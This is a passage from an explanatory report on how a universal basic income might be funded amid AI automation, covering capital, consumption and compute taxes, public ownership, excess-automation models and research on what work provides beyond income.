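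- Higher profits and the returns on existing assets face about 28 per cent. The company pays 21 per cent, and its shareholders pay about 9 per cent of the rest. The shareholders' rate is low because they owe no tax on a rising share price until they sell, and if they die first, nobody ever pays income tax on that gain.
- If AI's profits are split equally between these two categories, the average is 19 per cent. Dynan and colleagues lower this to 15 per cent to allow for tax evasion.

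If the gains went to both workers and capital owners in the top fifth, debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49. The tax treatment of capital therefore strongly affects how much of a UBI the growth could pay for.

The money saved in these scenarios isn't simply available for a UBI. A reduction of 49 points still leaves debt at 126 per cent of GDP, higher than today. Much of the improvement also comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points, while higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. For example, Social Security payments to people already retired rise with prices, not wages. If Congress let pensioners share in the growth, part of the improvement would disappear.

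### Taxing capital income

If labour's share of income falls far enough, governments can't make up the lost revenue by raising taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that such taxes could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay falls by 1 per cent. If ε is 0.5, taxes on wages could raise at most 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, but only 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent. All American taxes together raise about 25 per cent of GDP.

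The most direct answer is to tax capital income more. Dynan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who proposes raising the top rates of income and corporate tax and taxing heirs on gains made before they inherited. A wealth tax would also reach shares that their owners never sell. According to a study that Dynan and colleagues cite, California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2 per cent of their wealth per year from 2023 to 2025. But it is unclear whether the American constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

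The main objection to taxing capital is that it discourages saving and investment. This could also hurt workers, since wages in the models of automation depend on how quickly investors build more machines. Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish between the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, and economic rents, which are any returns above that. A tax on rents doesn't discourage investment, because the investment would still be worth making. Rents can come from a monopoly, a valuable piece of land or a data set that nobody else can copy.

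Rents are hard to identify, however. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth stake is eventually worth $1.1 billion. The investor made only 10 per cent overall, although the successful investment looks like an enormous rent on its own. If the government took most of the gain on the tenth company without compensating for the nine losses, few people would make such investments.

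Capital can also move abroad. A company can't easily move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one elsewhere or transfer its software to a subsidiary in a country with lower taxes. An agreement between countries would limit this, but each country would be tempted to stay out and attract the investment.

Land can't move, and taxing its unimproved value doesn't reduce the supply of land. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources together account for less than 5 per cent of income, so even a very high tax on land would pay for only a small part of the gross cost of a UBI.

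### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption should become the main source of revenue as labour's share of income falls. A 25 per cent tax on purchases has the same effect on wages as a 20 per cent income tax, because either way a worker who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods. Unlike a tax on wages, it also reaches people who live off their wealth. It doesn't discourage saving as long as the rate stays constant, because people then pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

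Paying $16,000 to every adult and $8,000 to every child would cost about 17 per cent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two-thirds of income, so the government would need a consumption tax of about 25 per cent on top of existing taxes. That tax would raise prices, and $16,000 would then buy only as much as $12,800 did before. To make up for this, the government would have to raise the adult payment to about $21,300 and the tax to about 33 per cent. These estimates assume that people would buy and report as much as before. At such high rates, more people would avoid the tax by paying tradespeople in cash or doing the work themselves.

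Poorer people spend more of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it. Equal payments would more than make up for this. With a 33 per cent tax and a payment of $21,300, a single adult would gain overall if they bought less than about $64,000 of goods and services a year, before tax.

A more serious problem is that very rich people spend only a small part of their gains. If the owner of an AI company gains $10 billion in a year and spends $20 million, a 25 per cent consumption tax collects $5 million, or 0.05 per cent of the gain. The rest stays untaxed until somebody spends it. Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes would fail if AI companies reinvested nearly everything they earned. In that case, they favour taxing AI capital directly.

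They compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 per cent of the capital each year, the same rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future. If people are less willing to put off consumption and AI capital grows quickly, the best rate is about 11 per cent. But the model assumes that an AI system owns all capital and that people have no income except the tax revenue, so it offers little guidance on what the rate should be while people still own the companies and have jobs.

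### Taxing AI and computing

Some proposals would tax AI itself, through a levy on computing hardware, on robots or on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood think who pays matters most. A tax on a family's chatbot subscription works like any other consumption tax, but a tax on the AI that plans a bakery's deliveries may push the bakery back to a more wasteful method. They would therefore exempt business use at first, though this would leave little to tax if businesses are the main customers.

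In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the government should subsidise AI while office and professional workers are better off than manual workers. It should tax AI once AI has lowered those workers' pay so much that they consider switching to manual jobs. AI at first narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes redistribution easier, but more AI widens the gap once manual workers are ahead. The model has no unemployment and isn't meant to show how to fund a UBI. Adding a UBI doesn't change the result.

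A token tax may also raise money only for a while. In their September 2026 survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI services to raise a shrinking share of income once AI can do all essential work, because most income would then go to the owners of the hardware. A tax on the hardware would raise money for longer, but it would discourage companies from building more, and they could avoid it more easily by building abroad.

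A tax on AI companies alone would require a definition of an AI company. A bank that builds its own AI models and a hospital that uses AI to read scans both earn money from AI, but no accountant could say exactly how much. Ordinary taxes on profits avoid this question. Some supporters of AI taxes mainly want to slow automation rather than raise money.

### Owning the companies

Instead of taxing profits, the public could own some of the companies that earn them. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, could pay its returns to citizens. Universal basic capital gives people a stake of their own. Sam Altman now prefers these kinds of policy to fixed payments.

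Ownership is attractive mainly because it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people also need less support. If AI makes companies extremely profitable, the income rises automatically. Dynan and colleagues add that a later government could reverse a tax increase more easily than it could take away people's shares. Companies also work hard to reduce their tax bills so that more is left for shareholders, who would now include the public.

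But the public must first acquire the shares. If the government borrows to buy them at the market price, that price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the government gains only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt. If it raises taxes to buy them, those taxes face the same objections as any others. The government could instead require companies to hand over shares. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes stakes of 1 to 5 per cent in firms that receive large public grants, computing capacity or contracts. AI companies could also voluntarily promise to share exceptional profits, under what Korinek and Lockwood call windfall clauses, but such a promise is a weak basis for people's incomes.

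A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need $81 trillion, nearly three times American GDP, to replace a UBI of $12,000 a year for 270 million adults. To pay each of them a dividend the size of Alaska's in 2019, $1,606, it would need about $11 trillion. At the same payout rate, a 5 per cent stake in companies together worth $10 trillion would pay each adult about $74 a year.

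Public ownership also gives politicians influence over companies, which they might use to protect jobs in their own districts or help friends. A fund that only tracks the whole stock market reduces this risk, but it misses companies that aren't yet listed, where investors may make much of the profit from AI. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

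With individual accounts, the government has to decide whether people may sell their stakes. If they can, some will sell early or invest badly, and ownership may become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people shouldn't be able to transfer them. But an asset that nobody can sell or borrow against is hard to distinguish from a government payment that varies with profits.

### Countries without AI companies

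Most proposals assume that the government can tax the companies that gain from AI. Suppose a call centre in the Philippines replaces 1,000 employees with a model that an American company runs. Wages that the Philippine government could tax become payments to a foreign company. If the call centre's American customers start using the model directly, the Philippines loses the business and has no local sale to tax.

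Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country might look smaller, because the people with the largest gains live elsewhere, but the country as a whole would have less income. A consumption tax helps somewhat, since a government can charge it on AI services that its residents buy from abroad. A country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, but only if it had the money. Otherwise, a basic income there would depend on transfers from richer countries, and an American UBI or citizens' fund would do nothing for the call-centre workers.

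### When the money would arrive

A government loses revenue as soon as a worker loses a job. In the United States, a worker earning $60,000 and their employer together pay about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes. Taxes on the profits from automation can take much longer to collect. An AI company that spends its earnings on new data centres can deduct much of the cost, and its shareholders pay no tax on their gains until they sell.

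The fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues gives an idea of the delay. The table shows how much additional tax the growth would bring for every $100 of GDP that the country would have had without it:

| Years from now | Additional GDP | Tax at 15 per cent | Tax at 25.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9 | $1.35 | $2.33 |
| 20 | $21 | $3.15 | $5.44 |
| 30 | $35 | $5.25 | $9.07 |

At 2024 incomes, the net cost of the poverty-line UBI is 2.67 per cent of GDP. With a 15 per cent tax, the additional revenue wouldn't cover this until well into the second decade, even if all of it went to the UBI. With a 25.9 per cent tax, it would nearly cover the cost after ten years. These figures assume that jobs disappear gradually. If AI displaced many workers within a few years, the government would need the money long before the revenue arrived.

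A government could borrow to cover the gap, which makes sense if it is confident of the later revenue. But American debt is already rising quickly, and the profits might be smaller than expected or move abroad. The government could also collect money earlier. Under one plan that Growiec and colleagues discuss, companies would have to buy permits before building robots or computing capacity, and the proceeds would go to citizens.

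Another risk of waiting until the gains are obvious, Dynan and colleagues warn, is that the people who own AI may by then have enough influence to block the taxes. They suggest that the government could start buying a modest number of shares now, or pass a law that starts the purchases automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level.

### Whether the payment keeps up with the economy

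The long-run cost of a UBI also depends on how quickly the payment grows. Suppose the average income is $60,000 and rises by 5 per cent a year, while prices rise by 2 per cent. A UBI of $12,000 starts at 20 per cent of the average income. Thirty years later it would be:

| How the payment changes | Payment after 30 years | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $12,000 | $12,000 | 5 per cent |
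| Rises with prices | About $21,700 | 8 per cent |
| Rises with average income | About $51,900 | 20 per cent |

Linking the payment to prices makes it more affordable over time. The net cost of an American UBI at the poverty line would have fallen from 9.35 per cent of GDP in 1967 to 2.67 per cent in 2024, because the economy grew while the poverty line rose only with prices. A payment linked to prices is enough if the purpose is to prevent poverty. But recipients fall further behind everyone else, so it doesn't give them a share in the gains from AI.

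For this reason, Growiec and colleagues argue that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If the payment grows with output, it can keep reducing inequality, but its gross cost never falls as a share of GDP. Linking the payment to capital income would make it grow even faster during the transition to full automation. If output rises from 100 to 150 and capital income from 40 to 70, a payment of $12,000 becomes $18,000 when linked to output and $21,000 when linked to capital income.

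Growiec and colleagues conclude that either a UBI or universal basic capital could permanently reduce inequality after full automation, provided that taxes on capital fund the UBI and the payment keeps up with capital income. Universal basic capital needs no rule to keep payments in line, because the income from the shares grows with the capital. With a UBI, capital owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases every year.

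### Would output growth prevent inflation?

Elon Musk claims that output would grow faster than the new money and so prevent inflation. That matters only if the government prints at least part of what it pays out, because payments funded by taxes don't require new money.

How much it could print depends on how fast output grows. If people always hold the same amount of money relative to their incomes, prices stay stable when the money supply grows at the same rate as output. This gives:

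new money as a share of GDP = money supply as a share of GDP × growth rate of output

Suppose the money supply is three-quarters of GDP, and the government creates all the new money and shares it equally among 270 million adults:

| Growth of output per year | New money without inflation | Payment per adult at 2024 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 2.25 per cent of GDP | About $2,400 |
| 18 per cent | 13.5 per cent of GDP | About $14,700 |
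| 74 per cent | 55.5 per cent of GDP | About $60,000 |

Growth of 18 per cent a year, as in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, could therefore support a basic income without taxes or inflation. A high income of $60,000 would require output to grow by 74 per cent a year. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, output is only 35 per cent higher after 30 years. The figures in the table are also too generous, because banks create money when they lend, which leaves less for the government to create.

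Musk's claim could be true, but only if growth far exceeded anything so far and came before the payments. Even if average prices stayed stable, house and land prices could rise, as in Pratyush Rai's objection.

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* agrees that AI will push prices down but rejects the policy, arguing that people would stop looking for new work just as their old jobs disappeared. If that happened while the economy still needed their labor, output would grow more slowly and the government could not print as much money without causing inflation.

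## Whether a basic income would sustain spending or curb excessive automation

Companies need people with incomes to buy what their machines produce. Martin Ford therefore argues that a basic income would protect the whole economy as well as the people who lose their jobs. Some economists also argue that firms automate more than is good even for themselves. A basic income could do more to sustain spending than to curb excessive automation.

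### Customers without wages

Ford argues that workers are also customers. If machines take over most jobs, people lose the wages they use to buy what the machines make, so sales fall and the economy shrinks. In Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, he says it doesn't matter if machines make everything, "but people have to have money to buy it", and he thinks a UBI should provide that money. In February 2026 a speculative essay from Citrini Research brought a similar idea to a wide audience. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes the essay's scenario, in which companies rush to replace their staff with AI, demand for their products disappears, and share prices fall by 38 per cent.

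Economists usually reply that money a firm no longer pays in wages still goes to someone. If a law firm replaces a $60,000 clerk with a $10,000 program, the software company receives $10,000, and the law firm's owners or clients are $50,000 better off. Albrecht (2026) points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the owners spend part of their income and save the rest, and the savings finance investment. Technology companies, for example, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Tyler Cowen adds in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that prices would fall until most people could afford the extra goods, and that the Federal Reserve could still stimulate spending. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that Citrini's scenario requires labour income to collapse and the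 owners of capital to spend none of their income.

The reply is right that somebody receives the income, but they may not spend enough of it to buy everything the economy can produce. Owners may try to save more than firms want to invest. Normally interest rates then fall, which makes borrowing cheaper, and firms invest the extra savings. If rates can't fall far enough, firms sell less and cut production, and output and income fall together until people save no more than firms invest.

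### How far spending could fall

The economist Alex Imas works through an extreme case. In the simplest model of Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. There is no investment, and output depends only on what people buy:

output = basic spending / (1 − share of additional income that people spend)

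Basic spending, the amount people spend whatever their income, starts at 38. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, people spend 62 per cent of additional income on average, and output is 38/0.38 = 100. If AI then reduces workers' share to 5 per cent, people spend only 23.5 per cent of additional income. Lower prices raise basic spending to 40, but output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

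A UBI would help in this model, because moving $100 from an owner to a worker raises spending by $70. But moving 17 per cent of output from owners to workers, about the gross cost of the poverty-line UBI as a share of GDP, would raise output only to about 62. Getting back to 100 would take a transfer of about 52 per cent. A UBI funded by taxes on other workers wouldn't help, because they would have spent the money themselves.

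Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy, partly because the labour share is unlikely to fall so far and partly because people keep finding new things to buy. The example's most important assumption, though, is that nobody invests what the owners save. Without investment, output in this example falls once the labour share drops below about 57 per cent, which is not an extreme level. When Imas adds investment to the model, investment has to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100.

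Whether investment and spending hold up depends partly on policy. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation can cause a slump if the central bank doesn't respond, and a boom if it keeps everyone employed. They don't predict a slump, but they see two limits on what the central bank can do:

- At first, automation reduces demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone in work. Pay in dollars adjusts slowly, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation.
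- Later, weak spending by workers may call for an interest rate below zero, which the central bank can't set in their model.

Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and make hiring cheaper. A UBI would also support incomes, but it wouldn't make hiring cheaper, so it would do less to contain inflation. A government could also tax excess profits and spend the money on public services, which Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* calls the most direct response.

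Ford's worry about timing is harder to dismiss. He thinks unemployment may rise before AI has produced much extra wealth, and that well-paid office workers will be among those affected. Households earning more than $250,000 accounted for nearly half of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's Analytics figures cited by Quartz. A UBI of $12,000 would replace less than 5 per cent of such an income. It would also stay the same size in a recession, while spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically as people lose their jobs.

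### Why firms might automate too much

Even companies that can see demand falling may keep replacing workers, because most of the lost sales belong to their competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this with N identical firms in one sector. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task at the start. The other symbols are:

- w is the wage for a task, c is what it costs to have AI do it, and s = w − c is the saving.
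- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending the sector loses when a firm automates one task.
- α is the share of its tasks that a firm automates.
- k measures how quickly integrating AI becomes harder. When a firm has automated a share α, integrating the next task costs kα.

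All firms sell the same amount at the same price, so they share any loss of sales equally. A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It continues until s = ℓ/N + kα. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop when s = ℓ + kα. As long as the results lie between 0 and 1, this gives:

each firm's choice: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

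best for the firms jointly: α = (s − ℓ)/k

excess automation: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use c/w = 0.30, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.30 as an illustration. If the wage is $50,000, AI costs $15,000 and the firm saves $35,000. The displaced worker recovers $15,000 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining $35,000 in the sector, so the sector loses $17,500 in spending (ℓ). When there are many firms, each bears almost none of this loss. Firms then automate 35,000/k of their tasks, twice the 17,500/k that would be best for them jointly.

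With k also at $50,000, the excess grows with the number of competitors:

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates | Best for the firms jointly | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 per cent | 35 per cent | None |
| 2 | 52.5 per cent | 35 per cent | 17.5 points |
| 7 | 65 per cent | 35 per cent | 30 points |
| Very many | 70 per cent | 35 per cent | 35 points |

At 35 per cent, each firm earns about $3,060 more per position than it would without AI. At 70 per cent, lost sales and integration costs cancel out the savings on wages, so firms gain nothing and workers are poorer than they would be without AI. A voluntary agreement to limit automation wouldn't last, since each firm could earn more by breaking it.

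### Why a UBI drops out of the formula

The UBI in this model adds a fixed amount to the sector's sales. If it brings each firm another $1 million, a firm receives that money whether it automates 35 or 70 per cent of its tasks, so it has no reason to change its plans. The UBI changes neither s nor ℓ. A tax on profits makes no difference either, because the choice that maximizes profit before a 30 per cent tax also maximizes it afterward. The UBI could even increase excess automation if higher sales attracted more firms into the sector.

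Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, raise η. If η rises from 0.30 to 0.65, ℓ falls by half to $8,750. Each lost job then does less damage to sales, so the best joint level of automation rises from 35 to 52.5 per cent of tasks. Firms don't automate any less, and with many competitors they still automate 70 per cent of tasks, so the excess shrinks from 35 to 17.5 percentage points.

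Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that a firm imposes on its competitors, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is $17,500 when there are many firms. It cuts the saving from automation to $17,500, so firms stop automating at 35 per cent. If the government spends the revenue on retraining or wage insurance, η rises and the tax can fall. A country that introduced the tax when others did not might drive automation abroad.

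They warn against applying their result to all UBI designs, and the way a government funds the UBI could change it. Suppose a 30 per cent tax on earnings pays for the UBI. A worker whose earnings fall by $35,000 then pays $10,500 less tax and loses only $24,500, so ℓ falls from $17,500 to $12,250. A negative income tax would have the same effect. However, the government must replace the lost revenue by borrowing or by taxing owners, because higher taxes on other workers would reduce those workers' spending instead.

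### How much depends on the assumptions

Setting λ at 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on the products of the sector they work in. Bank clerks, for example, spend far less than that on banking. If they spend 2 per cent of their salaries on it, ℓ is $700 and the excess is only 1.4 percentage points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a single-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But if the sector stands for the whole economy, the model should also count what everyone else spends. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the sector, and the money that firms pay for AI never returns to it.

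An extension of the model lets owners spend some of their profits. If integration costs are ignored, automation stops reducing total spending once owners spend a fraction ℓ/s of their gains in the sector. In the example, that fraction is half, the same share as workers spend. When integration costs are included, firms still automate too much. With seven firms and owners spending half their profits in the sector, automation falls only from 65 to about 61 per cent.

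The model also has no central bank. If a central bank or government kept total spending constant, one firm's layoffs would no longer reduce its competitors' sales, and the excess automation would disappear. A UBI could do the same if the government raised it whenever spending fell. The case for an automation tax is therefore strongest when the central bank has reached the limits that Fornaro and Wolf describe.

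Ford's unsold goods do not appear in the basic model either, because firms make the same amount however much they automate, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. The model counts the lower price as a loss for firms but not as a gain for their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, but acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

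### Workers who can't borrow

Firms may also automate too much because displaced workers can't borrow, a problem that income support can address directly. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi 2024) models displaced workers whose incomes fall at first and partly recover as they move to other occupations. These workers would like to borrow in the meantime but can't. Suppose an investment in automation costs a worker $10,000 this year and raises that worker's income by $11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 2 per cent this looks like a gain, but it may be a loss to someone who can't pay the rent this year. Firms in the model judge investments by the interest rate, so they automate too quickly.

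Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best tax on investment in automation would start at about 5 per cent, rise to between 6 and 7 per cent over a decade, and fade to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation would take 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 per cent and new generations would lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent, far below the 4 per cent in their 2022 working paper.

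If the government could give displaced workers enough money at the right time, this reason for the tax would disappear. Beraja and Zorzi note that even equal payments to everyone could do this, because the government would in effect be borrowing for people who can't. The payments would have to be large enough that nobody ran short, and the taxes needed to repay the debt could later leave poor households short of money again.

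A UBI would reduce the problem, but it spreads the money over both good and bad years. Take a worker who has $20,000 to spend this year and $50,000 next year. In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to this worker this year as next year. A UBI of $12,000 in both years reduces the ratio to 1.9. Paying all $24,000 in the first year reduces it to 1.1.

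Targeted support would still be expensive. To give workers in automated occupations the same benefit as the tax, the government would have to pay them an average of about $19,100 each over time, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. But $1.1 trillion is about a third of the gross cost of a $12,000 UBI for a single year.

The model's figures are based on the automation of routine jobs since 1980. Beraja and Zorzi point out that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. Their argument therefore applies more to office clerks with few savings than to marketing managers.

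### Taxing automation in practice

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best tax on robots is zero in its main case. But it compares long-run outcomes, and Beraja and Zorzi also see no reason to tax automation once workers have moved to other jobs. A temporary tax on automation would be compatible with both results.

Existing taxes may encourage too much automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that if the government can't set taxes on labour and capital at their best levels, an additional tax on automation can make the economy more efficient. The last tasks that firms automate are "so-so" automation, which barely raises productivity, so giving them back to people reduces productivity only slightly. Lower taxes on labour would also raise employment, and would not require anyone to define automation.

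AI makes it very difficult to define automation for tax purposes. A tax inspector can count the automated checkouts in a supermarket, but the same language model may replace one accountant and help another take on more clients. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could temporarily reduce subsidies for automation instead of adding a tax, and cite South Korea, which cut its tax credit for automation in manufacturing. A government that couldn't distinguish between the two uses of AI could reduce tax breaks for all software and equipment, but this would also make the tools that help workers more expensive.

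## What work provides besides income

A basic income that replaced every lost wage would not replace the other things a job provides. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had depended on a textile mill that had closed. The residents had more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and lost interest in clubs and politics. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in a shared purpose.

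The psychologist David Fryer replied that lack of money causes most of the harm, because people who can't pay their bills can't plan their lives. If he is right, a basic income would repair most of it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites an Australian survey that tested both explanations on unemployed people. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, a structured day and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether empty days cause unhappiness or result from it.

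Unemployment also affects how people judge their lives more than it affects their mood. Some of the research that Chan and colleagues review finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but feel about as good over an average day, because they spend more of it on leisure and many people don't enjoy working.

### Work compared with cash

Comparing employed with unemployed people can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues separated them in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned each refugee to an offer of paid survey work, about the same amount of money each week without work, or a control group.

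The work improved psychological wellbeing far more than the cash did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that the cash brought no psychological benefit and that the gains from work were concentrated among men. Although the workers were very poor, 66 per cent were willing to continue for a time without pay when the researchers offered them the chance.

This experiment is the best evidence that a payment can't replace everything a job provides, but the camps are an extreme setting. Rohingya refugees aren't allowed to take formal jobs in Bangladesh, and restrictions on movement keep them from much of the informal work nearby. An American with a basic income could take a course, coach a football team or look for another job, so being out of work would probably do them less harm. The experiment also tested a short spell of work, which the refugees may have welcomed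 partly because it was new.

### Missing work or breaking a norm

Unemployed people may suffer because they have nothing to do, or because other people expect them to work. If that expectation is the main cause, the harm might fade in a society where few people worked.

Retirement can help show whether unemployment harms people by leaving their days empty or by breaking the norm that they should work. Someone who is unemployed at 62 and retires at 63 may have the same income and spend the day in the same way. If empty days caused the harm, retiring wouldn't help, but if the norm did, retiring should bring relief, because pensioners aren't expected to have a job.

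Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a German household survey from 1984 to 2009. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life afterwards as before, while the long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied when they retired. Their gain was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain from marriage, according to a press summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The gain was larger for men, who may be under more pressure to have a job. A wider European study that Chan and colleagues cite found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant rise in state payments or social activity.

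The norm is probably only part of the explanation. Retirement also ends the job search, with its rejections, and replaces an uncertain benefit with a secure pension. Hetschko and colleagues say only that loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent". A basic income would also be secure and would not require a job search, so it might bring some of the same relief. But people tend to regard a pension as earned through decades of work, and they might not see a basic income that way.

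Other evidence suggests that norms matter. Across 29 studies, unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger expectation that people should work. It did less harm to people whose partner or other household members were also unemployed, and to people in regions with higher unemployment, even though new jobs are harder to find there.

But these studies come from places where most adults still worked, so they can't show what would happen if few did. In Marienthal the closure affected nearly everyone, yet the villagers became resigned rather than relaxed. Most of the Rohingya refugees had no regular work either, and a job still improved their wellbeing. Both groups were poor and had grown up expecting to work, so neither shows how people would live if they were comfortable and had never expected to work. And while unemployment may carry less stigma when it is common, a Danish study of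 factory closures found that job loss raised death rates more where unemployment was high.

The norm would also change slowly if jobs disappeared gradually. When AI had taken the jobs of 10 per cent of adults, the other 90 per cent would still be working. The first people displaced would therefore face most of today's stigma, even if it disappeared by their grandchildren's time.

### Leaving work by choice

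Many people who choose to stop working live well without a job. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people into retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for 25 per cent, and improved for 5 per cent. The 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who feel they were forced out do worse, even when researchers account for health and income. Similarly, in a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

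Volunteering can provide some of what a job did. Studies of older adults find benefits from as little as one hour a week, with little further gain beyond two. Healthier and happier people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain part of the difference between volunteers and non-volunteers. Several studies also find that retirement speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, an effect that measures of life satisfaction don't capture.

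Most people with jobs would probably not leave them for a basic income. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would bring in almost $16,000 a year at a return of 4 per cent, about as much as the poverty-line UBI. Many of the Swedish winners took some unpaid leave or reduced their hours.

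A UBI gives people with jobs more choice about how much to work. It does less for someone whose occupation has disappeared, because that person can choose study, volunteering or leisure but not the old job. The payment still helps, but it can't replace a job, which is a reason to add other measures or to spend the money on jobs instead.

### What people say they want

In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, reported a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. The survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people, so that most people had no traditional job. According to Dynan and colleagues, 67 per cent thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, while 21 per cent thought it would be mostly good because people could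 pursue what matters to them.

Surveys that make people choose between jobs and cash find more support for jobs, but the size of the lead varies:

| Survey | Situation | Jobs | Cash | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurti, 12,000 Americans | AI and robots do almost all paid work | 39 per cent | 31 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Blue Rose Research, 6,594 Americans | Some workers lose their jobs to AI | 54 per cent | 17 per cent | 29 per cent |
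| Collective Intelligence Project, 1,041 people in 64 countries | AI does most tasks | 52 per cent | 39 per cent | 9 per cent |

The wording probably explains some of the difference between the American surveys. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), respondents chose between "good-paying jobs" and money to meet "basic needs", which makes the jobs sound more generous. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses that report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, since the report ends by testing which videos about AI win votes for Democrats. But people may also have good reasons to answer differently, because creating jobs for some displaced workers is easier to imagine than creating them for nearly everybody.

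The international survey in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* isn't representative, because it recruited people online and two-thirds were under 35. Its North American respondents were more evenly divided, with 47 per cent favouring jobs and 41 per cent favouring income.

Many people support both a guaranteed income and government-provided jobs when they don't have to choose between them. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans what the government should do if machines became able to do many human jobs. Sixty per cent favoured a guaranteed income, and 58 per cent favoured a federal programme that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster and more cheaply. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against a UBI, but better evidence that voters would want the government to provide jobs too.

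### A guaranteed job

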